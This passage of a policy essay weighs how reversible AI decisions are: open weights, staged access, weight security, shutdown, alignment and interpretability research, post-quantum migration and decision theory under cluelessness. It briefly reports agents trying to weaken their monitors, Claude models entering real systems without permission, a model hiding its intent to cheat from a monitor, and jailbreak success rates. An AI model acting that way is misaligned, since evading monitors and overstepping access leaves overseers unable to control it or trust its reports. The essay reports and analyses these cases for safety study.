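The cuts removed only about a tenth of the model's successes, and the released version, K3.1 Pro, still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. But the cuts kept it below DeepSeek's open model, which people could already download. The uncut version would have scored almost five points above DeepSeek's. So the release added a lot of hacking ability compared with K3, but on this test it added none beyond what DeepSeek's model already provided.

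The precaution is also easy to reverse, since Moonshot can put the material back into a later model if the cuts prove unnecessary. Unfortunately, anyone with the weights could also train K3.1 Pro on the missing material. The 81% doesn't measure how far that would raise its score, but a test like OpenAI's would.

Comparing each model only with the latest rival can hide a large total increase. If ten companies each publish a model that scores three points higher than the last, each can truthfully say that its own release added little, but together they have added thirty points that nobody can take back. A government could detect the total increase by also comparing new models with what was freely available on a fixed date, such as a year earlier.

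GLM-5.3 is the best test so far of what happens when a very capable hacking model becomes freely available. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never got past the safeguards on Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

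A month after Z.ai published the weights, Nathan Lambert, who writes in defence of open models, saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Claude Mythos in April. A wave of critical security flaws followed, and some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his view but is nervous about it, and he suspects "fine" was the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

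Lambert points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. But the other steps may be getting cheaper. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack Firefox after Mozilla publishes a security fix but before users receive it. The model did so from the published fixes, using about $1,000 of computing. The test shows that criminals could do the same, but it isn't evidence that any have.

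The evidence so far suggests that open models have made attacks easier without causing a disaster. This is less reassuring about future models than about those already published, because the first clear sign that a model was too dangerous to publish would come after people had downloaded it.

### Letting a few people use a model first

Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software before attackers had a similar model. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They estimate that the head start lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3 arrived.

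Other estimates of the gap are similar. AISI found that leading open models released in 2026 were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind. A developer that holds back a model like Mythos therefore gains about half a year, but that time will be wasted if software companies don't fix the flaws.

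How much Glasswing achieved also depends on what its members could have found without Mythos. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that Mythos was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. So existing tools might have found some of the 10,000 flaws. But if a model is much better at exploiting flaws, that is a good reason to give it to defenders first, even if it is no better at finding them.

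On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Two weeks later, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government was later able to restrict Fable only because Anthropic still controlled access to it.

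Staged access does well on most of the checklist. The developer can easily withdraw the model, and a mistake affects few people. But mistakes are harder to notice, because a few dozen careful organisations won't use a model in all the ways the public will. Staged access also favours whoever the developer chooses. A large bank may get the model months before a volunteer who maintains software the bank depends on.

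Hosted models aren't completely safe either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the companies that run those models can fix them for every user at once.

### Why theft removes the choice to wait

A developer can withhold a model only while no one else has a copy. Someone who steals the weights can use the model immediately, strip out its safeguards and pass it on. Theft therefore has the disadvantages of open release without the benefits of public scrutiny and competition.

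In the earlier two-period example, waiting a year was worth 5 if nobody else had the system and −1 if a competitor deployed it anyway. If *s* is the probability that a thief steals the system and deploys it at the start of the year, waiting is worth

5 − 6*s*

With a 50% chance of theft, this comes to 2. Cutting the chance to 10% raises it to 4.4, so better security would be worth up to 2.4. But it would be worth nothing to a government about to publish the weights.

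One inexpensive way to protect a model's weights is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold them, which gives the developer more time to catch a thief. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) puts the number of weights in Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. If each takes up one byte, the whole model is 2.8 terabytes. A thief could copy that in about six hours at one gigabit a second, but would need 26 days at a hundredth of that speed.

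Stopping a determined government from stealing model weights is much harder. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to attack model weights and five levels of security, and recommended keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access. They thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach the highest level. A major drawback is slower work, because researchers who can't copy the weights to their own machines will run fewer experiments. Outside testers may also find it harder to get the access they need.

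Companies have a commercial reason to protect their model weights, so some of this security would pay for itself even if AI turned out to be harmless. But a company will usually spend only enough to protect its own business, and most of the damage from a stolen model could fall on other people. Security beyond what the business needs is insurance against AI being dangerous, and governments may have to require it or help pay for it.

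### Stopping a system already in use

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, in *THE Journal*, reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

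If AI turns out well, a rule like this does little harm beyond the tasks that models abandon. But its value depends on how well training makes models follow it, and OpenAI's agents have already tried to weaken the systems that monitored them. A company therefore also needs a way to stop a model without relying on its cooperation, such as cutting off its computing power or cancelling its passwords, and should test this regularly.

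Stopping a system doesn't undo what it has already done. An employer that shuts down an AI agent can't unsend its emails, and shutting down the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal wouldn't have undone the breach. To roll an agent back, the employer needs an earlier version that still works, copies of the data from before the mistake and a record of what the agent changed. If the agent deals with other companies, they may have already acted on its decisions. One simple precaution is to hold an agent's payments and deletions for an hour so that someone has time to cancel them.

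### When people come to depend on AI

Withdrawing an AI system may be technically easy and still do serious harm. A hospital that uses AI to read scans can turn it off in a minute, but if the hospital has stopped training radiologists, it may have nobody to read the scans the next day. Similarly, a developer that withdraws a faulty model may harm more patients than if it left the model running while engineers fixed it.

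Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which some sectors can't switch back, also shows what a way back is worth. It is worthwhile for a sector to adopt AI only if the yearly gain is more than

*μληL*

where *μ* is the probability that AI is harmful, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a coming disaster strikes, *η* is the chance that the sector will be unable to switch back, and *L* is the total loss from being stuck. Suppose *μ* is 20%, *λ* is 10%, *η* is 50% and *L* is 300. AI must then bring a gain of at least 3 a year. If the sector keeps enough trained staff to halve the chance of getting stuck, a gain of 1.5 is enough. A sector that was going to adopt AI anyway should therefore be willing to pay up to 1.5 a year to keep those staff.

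Collingridge also described how an industry can create the dependence it expects. In what he called the hedging circle, planners build power stations in case demand grows quickly, consumers get used to plentiful electricity, and the growth in demand seems to prove the planners right. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that expansion then looks safer than investing in efficiency or smaller sources of power, because planners worry mainly about running short. Something similar could happen if companies build huge data centres and then offer cheap AI to fill them.

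Collingridge's remedy was to keep several options available and prefer small units with low fixed costs. A hospital could use two AI suppliers, or keep a copy of an open model as a reserve. Once a model's weights are public, no supplier can withdraw them. This makes a safe model more dependable, but it also means a dangerous one can't be recalled.

### Caution can be permanent too

Governments can also make mistakes by being too careful. Winter and Bullock warn that rules tend to last longer than people expect, and that changing course can be difficult and costly. Companies may hire lawyers and design products to suit a rule, and then oppose its repeal because it keeps out new competitors. Repealing a bad rule can't restore the benefits people missed while it was in force, least of all to patients who died during the delay.

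Judged by the checklist, an overcautious rule is hard to correct mainly because people don't notice the mistake. Nobody knows who would have benefited from a useful product that a rule prevented, whereas people harmed by a released model can complain.

Critics of AI regulation often compare it to the regulation of nuclear power. Winter and Bullock think that excessive rules arguably kept nuclear energy from becoming cheap and plentiful, and that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people as a result. This assumes that looser rules would have led to many more reactors, and that these would have replaced coal and other polluting fuels. If so, caution about nuclear power allowed deaths from air pollution that building reactors today can't undo.

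Collingridge drew a different lesson from the same industry, treating nuclear power as an example of an inflexible technology. Reactors are large, expensive and slow to build, and they depend on specialised infrastructure, so correcting a mistake takes a lot of time and money. This helps to explain why governments wanted to settle safety questions before construction, though it doesn't show that the rules were right.

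Data centres resemble reactors in this way, but the models running in them don't. A developer can replace a hosted model far more quickly than an energy company can redesign a reactor, so there is less need to prove every detail safe in advance. The comparison is therefore a fair warning against strict licensing of hosted models with modest abilities. It doesn't apply to published weights, because anyone can copy them and the developer can't recall the copies. A published model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be more like a privately owned nuclear weapon than a power station.

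Legislators can make a cautious rule easier to reverse by giving it an end date or requiring a review of what it has prevented. But companies may wait for a temporary rule to expire, and investors may be unwilling to pay for safety equipment that the law might not require in two years.

### What reversibility costs

Many ways of keeping AI decisions reversible would be worth paying for even if AI never became dangerous. Backups and records of an agent's actions help with ordinary software faults, and a contract that lets a customer change suppliers helps when a supplier raises its prices or goes bankrupt. These measures are worthwhile whether or not AI becomes dangerous, as long as they cost less than the everyday problems they prevent.

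Hosting a model for a few weeks before publishing its weights gives the developer time to withdraw it if it proves dangerous. If it proves safe, people who want their own copies have lost only those weeks. Longer delays deprive them of more, and a rule that kept weights closed forever would make sense only if the danger were large.

Speed matters most when people urgently need what the technology offers. Croy suggests that it may be reasonable to accept less flexibility in the search for an AIDS treatment, for example. Similarly, a hospital whose patients have no other treatment might sensibly use a new AI system before there is a good way to replace the system. Urgent need is a much weaker reason to publish a model's weights, since the hospital can use a hosted model in the meantime.

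Croy proposes that some of the options under development, rather than all of them, should be easy to correct. This works well for hospitals, because if a few keep their old methods and the AI turns out to be harmful, the others can relearn those methods from them. It doesn't work for model weights, because nine careful developers can't make up for a tenth that publishes a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

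## Which research and defences help however AI turns out?

Once people have copied a dangerous model, nobody can recall it. Researchers can make such a model less likely by learning to build systems that do what people intend, and governments can prepare for one by making the world harder to damage. Some of this work would be worth doing even if AI never became dangerous.

### The case for alignment research

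A hospital won't let an AI system prescribe drugs unless it trusts the system to do what the doctors meant. Better alignment would therefore let people use AI for more important work if AI turns out well, and it would also reduce the danger if AI turns out badly. Suppose a research programme costs 1 unit of money, adds benefits worth 5 if AI turns out well, and prevents losses worth 15 if it turns out badly. The net gain is 4 or 14, so people can support the programme without predicting which will happen.

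Recent failures show how much better security and alignment could help. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into real computer systems without permission on three occasions. The company had switched off their safeguards against hacking for a test, and a faulty test environment gave them access to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Customers have reason to want both faults fixed, whatever they think about the risk of extinction from AI.

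Companies have less reason to pay for research on future AI systems than on current ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought most language models were already "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. If he is right, companies will pay for much of the work that helps in the good case, but the work that matters most in the bad case will depend more on governments and donors.

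### Three ways it could do harm

Alignment research can speed up AI. In 2022 OpenAI trained a model called InstructGPT on people's ratings of its answers. The raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The technique came partly from safety research, but it also helped make ChatGPT popular with millions of people, which drew more money into the AI race. Other companies might have found the technique soon anyway. But if faster progress left less time for other precautions and made the bad case worse by 20, the programme above would gain 4 in the good case and lose 6 in the bad one. That would make it a one-sided bet, worth making only if the bad case were less than 40% likely.

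An AI system that does what its owner wants is also more useful to a bad owner. Dictators depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and obedient machines could replace them. Researchers can train models to refuse illegal orders, but a model that can refuse its owner might also refuse to shut down. Alignment research can't settle who should control AI, so its value if AI turns out badly depends partly on laws and on how many people share that control.

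False confidence in an alignment method could do the most damage. Suppose launching a system is worth 100 if the method works and −300 if it fails. The developer thinks the method is 90% likely to work, so launching appears to have an expected value of 60. If the true probability is 60%, the expected value is −60, and a developer that would have held the system back without the method would have been better off not having it.

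In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2018) concludes that it is better for researchers to reject a method that would have worked than to trust one that will fail. One way to do this is to prefer methods that need fewer assumptions. A method that needs five independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true, has a 59% chance of working, and one that needs four has a 66% chance. But Worley makes an exception to this rule. Assuming that an AGI has no mind is safer, because methods that work only on algorithms and behaviour don't require one. Worley thinks those methods will probably fail, however, and so recommends assuming that an AGI has a mind. Rejecting good methods also does harm if patients die waiting for the benefits of AGI or if a competitor launches one using a worse method.

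Outsiders can't yet do much to correct a developer's overconfidence. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing and METR kept its conclusions, but a reviewer who sees only the developer's account can catch bad reasoning more easily than missing evidence.

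### Reading what a model doesn't write down

Interpretability research looks inside a model to work out how it produces its answers. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain models completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

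Part of the reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic's researchers have trained Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary language. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The team also uses interpretability to investigate why models have misbehaved.

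The new priorities suit short timelines. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, a monitor that works in 2027 is worth more than a complete theory in 2035. If transformative AI is decades away, the complete theory might be the better investment, but a company under pressure to fix this year's models is unlikely to fund it. Universities could keep some of the theoretical work going fairly cheaply.

A translated thought may also be wrong, and developers can ruin a good monitor by training the model against it. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. A developer that trains a model until the monitor stops flagging problems could get the same result. The monitor is more trustworthy if developers keep it out of training and use it only to find problems.

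The three objections therefore apply very unevenly. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Research | Speeds up AI | Helps a bad owner | Creates false confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | A lot | A lot | Somewhat |
| Reading models' internal activity | Somewhat | A little | A lot, if people treat it as proof |
| Monitoring and restricting AI agents | A little | Somewhat | Somewhat |
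| Building faulty models to study how they fail | A little | A little | A little |

Training models to follow instructions has the weakest claim to public money, since companies will pay for it anyway and two of the objections apply most strongly to it. Studying failures has the strongest claim. Publishing a failure may embarrass a developer, but it makes people trust a bad method less and can save a company from an expensive mistake even if AI turns out well.

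### Dangers that are older than AI

Influenza and computer crime would be worth defending against even without AI. If AI makes them worse, the same defences become more valuable.

Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use. A later modelling study found that having vaccines ready within 100 days could have saved about 8 million more lives. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, asked for $3.5 billion over five years to make that speed possible. Even with only a 10% chance that a similar pandemic occurs and the plan works, the money would save 800,000 lives on average, at under $4,400 each. This estimate doesn't account for AI, and the expected benefit would be larger if AI made engineered pandemics more likely.

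Stopping infections early would be better still. Laboratories can look for new viruses in sewage, and special ultraviolet lamps can kill germs in the air of an occupied room. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, these lamps cut the level of airborne bacteria by 98%. The experiment didn't measure infections, and a school full of coughing children would be a harder test. But unlike a vaccine, the lamps can be used before anyone has identified the virus.

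Some pandemic research could help attackers more than defenders. In 2021 the US government began a $125 million project to collect unknown animal viruses and find out which might infect people. Critics warned that a list of the most dangerous viruses would guide terrorists, and the government dropped the project in 2023. Better masks and cleaner air carry hardly any of this risk.

Repairing software is getting cheap. In the final of a US government competition in August 2025, AI systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Today's models are far better at finding and exploiting flaws, as Project Glasswing showed, so the hard part is increasingly installing repairs before attackers learn to exploit the flaws.

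Programmers can also avoid whole classes of flaws. Google began writing new Android code in languages that prevent common memory errors, and the share of Android's security flaws caused by these errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The switch took years and required retraining, but it protects phones from both criminals and AI systems.

Hardening infrastructure often means keeping a way to run it without computers. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours. The blackout would have lasted much longer if the grid operators had removed the manual controls to save money. The same controls help after a storm or a faulty software update, so an operator has reason to keep them even if it doubts that AI will be dangerous.

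### Build the shields first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned this into a general strategy in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He argues that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, rather than speed up or slow down all technology. He also wants these defences to work without giving a central authority more power, because a government that protects people through mass surveillance is also dangerous.

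Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar measures, though they see AI differently. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that developers can't reliably stop misuse inside a model because harm depends on context. When a fraudster asks a model for a persuasive email, the request may contain nothing that reveals the fraud. They would put most defences downstream of the model, in places such as email filters and banks' checks. They also want to build resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with harm when it comes, through early warning systems, more AI tools for the people who defend software, and stronger democratic institutions. They think these measures would help whatever AI becomes.

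Some people expect society to adopt AI over decades, which would give defenders time to learn. People who expect superintelligence soon don't think defenders will have that time. Yudkowsky and Soares would regard better email filters as useful against fraud but irrelevant to survival, so they want a ban on building superintelligence.

Buterin's view is somewhere between theirs. He put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 10%, and in a follow-up in January 2025 he worried that defences might not be ready if superintelligence came within a few years. He therefore suggested building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. So people who support the same defences can still disagree about whether those defences are enough.

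### The move to post-quantum encryption

Public-key encryption lets people who have never met exchange secrets online. Most of it still relies on problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that a big enough quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one, but the US Government Accountability Office's *Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that most industry experts expect one, possibly as soon as the 2030s. The replacement, post-quantum encryption, relies on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. The main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

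On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack, found by Claude, on problems involving structured lattices. The repeating patterns in these lattices make encryption faster but give attackers something to exploit. For a lattice of size *n*, the number of steps grows roughly like 2 to the power *n* in older attacks and more like *n* to the power log *n* in the new one. With *n* at 256, as in the American standards, these rough formulas give 2²⁵⁶ and 2⁶⁴ steps.

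But the formulas leave out factors that make the new attack enormously slower in practice. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The best older attacks need vastly less computation, but even those are far beyond anyone's reach. The panel expects the new attack to improve but can't tell whether it will ever threaten real systems. Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower but give attackers less to exploit.

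The panel advised organisations to continue the move, because waiting would leave them with older encryption that a much smaller quantum computer could break. It also recommended:

- using the highest security level each application can support
- combining methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both
- designing systems so that engineers can replace one method quickly
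- standardising more kinds of encryption, even if some are less efficient.

On 3 December, NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to speed up the move to them "aggressively", starting with high-risk and critical systems. Five weeks earlier, it had published a plan to disallow quantum-vulnerable cryptography after 2035. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that the plan also set earlier federal milestones of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for digital signatures.

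Another reason for the hurry was an announcement by American security agencies on 2 December that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that these discoveries are separate from the published lattice results and that officials haven't named the methods affected. Some outside experts suspect the discoveries include a way to attack elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, without a quantum computer. If they are right, the old encryption could fail long before the 2030s.

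The table shows what happens in each case to someone who uses the old encryption, the lattice standards or both in combination.

| What attackers can break | Old encryption | Lattice encryption | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Old encryption only | Exposed | Safe | Safe |
| Lattice encryption only | Safe | Exposed | Safe |
| Both | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

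Combining the two is at least as secure as either alone, though it makes systems slower and more complicated. It fails only in the last row, where a third method and the ability to change quickly would matter. In June 2026, five months before Anthropic's results, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) warned against relying on one family of structured lattices.

Finding weaknesses before people depend on a method also helps. In July Anthropic reported that Claude had weakened HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard. The Hacker News (2026) puts the estimated work needed to break HAWK's smallest version at 2³⁸ steps, down from 2⁶⁴, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break, and no production system was at risk. If the discovery had come a few years later, it could have forced an expensive replacement.

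The White House's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) estimated that moving federal agencies to post-quantum encryption would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. This rough figure excludes national security systems, and businesses will have their own costs. If a break of the old encryption would do $100 billion of damage to federal agencies, the move would be worthwhile at any chance of a break above about 7%.

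Delaying the migration to quantum-resistant encryption also does permanent harm, because spies can copy encrypted files now and read them once they can break the encryption. If a quantum computer that can break it arrives in 12 years, the migration takes 5, and files must stay secret for 10, spies will be able to read copied files sent during the last three years of the migration before their 10 years are up. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is that it is already too late to protect everything if the years of secrecy plus the years of migration exceed the years until such a computer arrives.

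But Soghoian warns that a rushed encryption upgrade could take important systems down if it lacks the years of planning and testing that went into fixing dates in old software before the year 2000. American agencies aren't ready to go much faster. GAO found that none of the 24 it examined had fully carried out the recommended preparations, partly because they lacked experts and a process for listing where they used vulnerable encryption. Making that list is a good first step because an agency needs it whichever encryption method turns out to be weak.

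Moving to the new encryption is unusually likely to prove worthwhile. If AI brings a scientific boom, it will probably bring quantum computers and better mathematics sooner, so we would need the new encryption as much as if AI turned out badly. If AI changes little, engineers may still build a quantum computer. The money would be largely wasted only if no one ever broke the old methods, and even then agencies would have a better idea of what is running on their computers.

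### When the attacker is much more capable

Sarma and colleagues observe that tools made for demanding scenarios often work in easier ones. The reverse is less often true. For example, a defence that stops criminals may not stop a superintelligence.

Suppose an attacker has 100 independent ways to attack, and defenders block each with 99% reliability. The chance that they block all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising the reliability to 99.9% raises that chance to about 90%, but if a more capable attacker finds 1,000 ways to attack, the chance falls back to about 37%. Defenders therefore have to improve about as fast as the attacker finds new routes, and they can't block a route that nobody has imagined. Such routes can exist even in fields that experts have studied for decades, as with Anthropic's lattice attack.

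Physical defences hold up better. A good air filter removes engineered viruses as effectively as natural ones, and even a very intelligent program can't switch on an unplugged machine. An AI system could still persuade or bribe someone to plug the machine back in, or release several viruses that spread in different ways. These defences are therefore most useful against people with AI tools, and against AI systems that still need human help or have only a few chances to attack. They might also delay a more capable system long enough for people to notice and respond.

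Defenders can use AI too, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to keep them in balance with attackers. AI did help defenders with software flaws, but against a misaligned superintelligence they would need AI that was similarly capable and also trustworthy, so their defence would depend on alignment research having worked. For anyone who expects such a system within two years, alignment and ways to slow development deserve more resources than air filters, though the filters would still be worth buying for influenza.

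### Preparing for job loss

Unlike most safety measures, preparing for job loss matters mainly in the good case, because AI may be most likely to replace workers when it works well. An economy could have new medicines and cheap goods while millions of people lost their income. As voters, they might also demand bans that kept useful systems off the market.

Wage insurance is one of the better candidates. It temporarily pays people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one part of the difference. A US scheme offered this to workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that those eligible returned to work sooner, and concluded that the scheme probably paid for itself through taxes and lower benefit payments. Wage insurance helps after any economic shock, so it would be worth having even if AI changed little. But it only works while there are other jobs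 to take. If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, governments would need to give people income without work, perhaps through taxes on AI companies or shares in them.

Sarma and colleagues think governments can adjust workforce policy in response to job losses they observe. This makes sense for payments, because job losses, unlike deaths, can be eased after they happen, and paying millions of people to prepare for losses that never come would be wasteful. But the payment system has to be in place beforehand. When the pandemic put tens of millions of Americans out of work in 2020, states ran emergency benefits through outdated computers. Many people waited weeks for their money, and federal auditors later estimated that fraud had cost between $100 billion and $135 billion.

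A government could therefore build a reliable payment system now and agree in advance how far employment must fall to trigger larger payments. The system would also be useful in an ordinary recession. It would do almost nothing to prevent an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, so it can't replace the other defences.

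## Is any action robust once unforeseen effects are counted?

Wage insurance and air filters look safe because people can foresee most of their effects. Many AI safety measures also have effects that nobody can foresee. A testing rule that delays the most careful company by six months might let a careless one take the lead, or it might give two governments time to reach an agreement. Either effect could matter far more than anything the tests find, and could last as long as civilisation does. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty complex cluelessness. If every safety measure is subject to it, none is robust, because people have tested them only against the scenarios they could describe.

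### When a range of probabilities gives no answer

Suppose a safety measure is worth 10 if it helps and −10 if it backfires. If *p* is the probability that it helps, its expected value is 20*p* − 10. A government that put *p* at 70% would expect to gain 4 and should go ahead.

But the evidence may be too thin to support 70% over 60% or 40%. Many philosophers think a reasonable person should then hold imprecise probabilities, meaning the set of all probabilities the evidence allows. If that set runs from 25% to 90%, the measure's expected value runs from −5 to +8.

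Under the maximality rule, a government should prefer one option to another only if the first has the higher expected value at every probability in the set. Doing nothing is worth 0, while the measure's expected value is positive at 90% and negative at 25%, so the rule permits both acting and refraining.

This differs from a tie, where a bonus of 1 would make the measure better. Here the bonus only moves the range to between −4 and +9, and the rule still gives no answer. The bonus would have to be more than 5 for the rule to favor the measure, so a small, certain benefit, such as fewer ordinary software faults, isn't enough to decide between the two options.

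We can still rank some actions. A version of the measure that has the same effects but costs 2 more is worth between −7 and +6. That range overlaps with the original's, but the original is worth 2 more whichever probability we use, so nobody should choose the more expensive version.

*A note against the maximality rule* gives the example of an AI pause with a 45% to 65% chance of reducing existential risk. With the same stakes as above, the pause would be worth between −1 and +3. The maximality rule doesn't favour the pause, even though most of that range is positive.

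The philosopher Adam Elga pointed out a more serious fault in the rule. Suppose one bet pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5, but someone whose probabilities of rain run from below 40% to above 60% may turn down each bet in turn and miss that gain. Elga concludes in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that a perfectly rational person's probabilities must be precise. In AI policy, too, two one-sided bets that nobody could justify separately may together produce a gain whichever way AI turns out.

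Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, admits these faults but finds faults in the alternatives too. One alternative, which judges each option by its lowest expected value, would reject the safety measure because of the −5. Mogensen thinks rationality may allow such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. He considers maximality too plausible to rule out, though he doesn't claim it is correct.

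### A wish or a life

Mogensen applies the rule to two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to seriously ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500 per wish. The Against Malaria Foundation hands out bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the foundation saved the life of a child under five for about $4,500. The Against Malaria Foundation seems clearly better if only these effects count.

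But saving children also changes the size of the population, as in Greaves's malaria example. More children survive, though parents who expect this may have fewer, and studies disagree about which effect is larger. Whether the population grows or shrinks, the change could slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction.

Mogensen cites an estimate by Bostrom that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. On that figure, raising the risk by one part in ten quadrillion would cancel out saving a life. Nobody has evidence nearly that precise about how bed nets affect extinction risk. Mogensen concludes that some of the probabilities a reasonable person should hold will favour granting wishes over providing bed nets, so under maximality someone who cares only about doing the most good needn't prefer the nets.

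Mogensen doubts that even work aimed directly at preventing extinction escapes the problem of unforeseen effects. There is no good evidence that efforts such as warning people about AI achieve their ultimate aims, and none is likely soon, because the results would take too long to appear.

He can't prove that a reasonable person's probabilities must be so spread out, and says his case rests largely on intuition. He is even inclined to believe the usual conclusions about which charities do the most good, but he lacks a decision theory that supports them without understating our ignorance.

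### What nobody has thought of

Mogensen's examples are all effects that someone has already thought of. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness* argues that they understate the problem because they leave out important considerations that nobody has discovered yet.

Anthony DiGiovanni built his argument around these in a series of essays in 2025. His target is impartial altruism, which gives weight to everyone's welfare, however distant they are in space or time. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*, sets out three premises:

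1. To prefer one action on impartial grounds, people must in some sense expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to weigh all the consequences, would find it better.
2. If people understand the consequences too vaguely, they have no basis for expecting this.
3. They do understand them that vaguely, for every pair of actions.

He concludes that impartial altruism gives nobody a reason to prefer any action to any other.

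The third premise depends on what he calls unawareness, which means having an incomplete list of possible outcomes, many of them too vague to value. A person who had never heard of the alignment problem, for example, might want to hurry towards superintelligence so that it could prevent other disasters. Someone who is merely uncertain can list the possible outcomes and say how good each one is, like a gambler who doesn't know which number will come up.

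DiGiovanni adapts expected value to this situation as follows:

1. List the possibilities you can think of, and add a catch-all for everything you have missed.
2. Break each possibility into more specific versions, and give each version a value. "AI takes over" might mean a universe of machines that feel nothing or a flourishing society of digital minds.
3. Since nothing tells you exactly how likely each version is, use every set of probabilities that your evidence allows.
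4. Calculate the expected value under each of them. One action is better than another only if it comes out ahead every time.

DiGiovanni argues that the assumption that the catch-all affects every action equally, and so cancels out, fails whenever someone makes a discovery. For example, a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds might realise that the campaign could help a misaligned AI win people's sympathy. The campaigner should then probably revise their view of the dangers they haven't discovered yet, but no rule determines by how much. What people discover also depends on their interests and whom they talk to.

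A reader, Robi Rahman, thought this was good news because people who know which way their estimates are biased can correct them. DiGiovanni answered that people do have information about the biases, but it points in several directions and leaves the overall correction unclear.

### A worked case from AI safety

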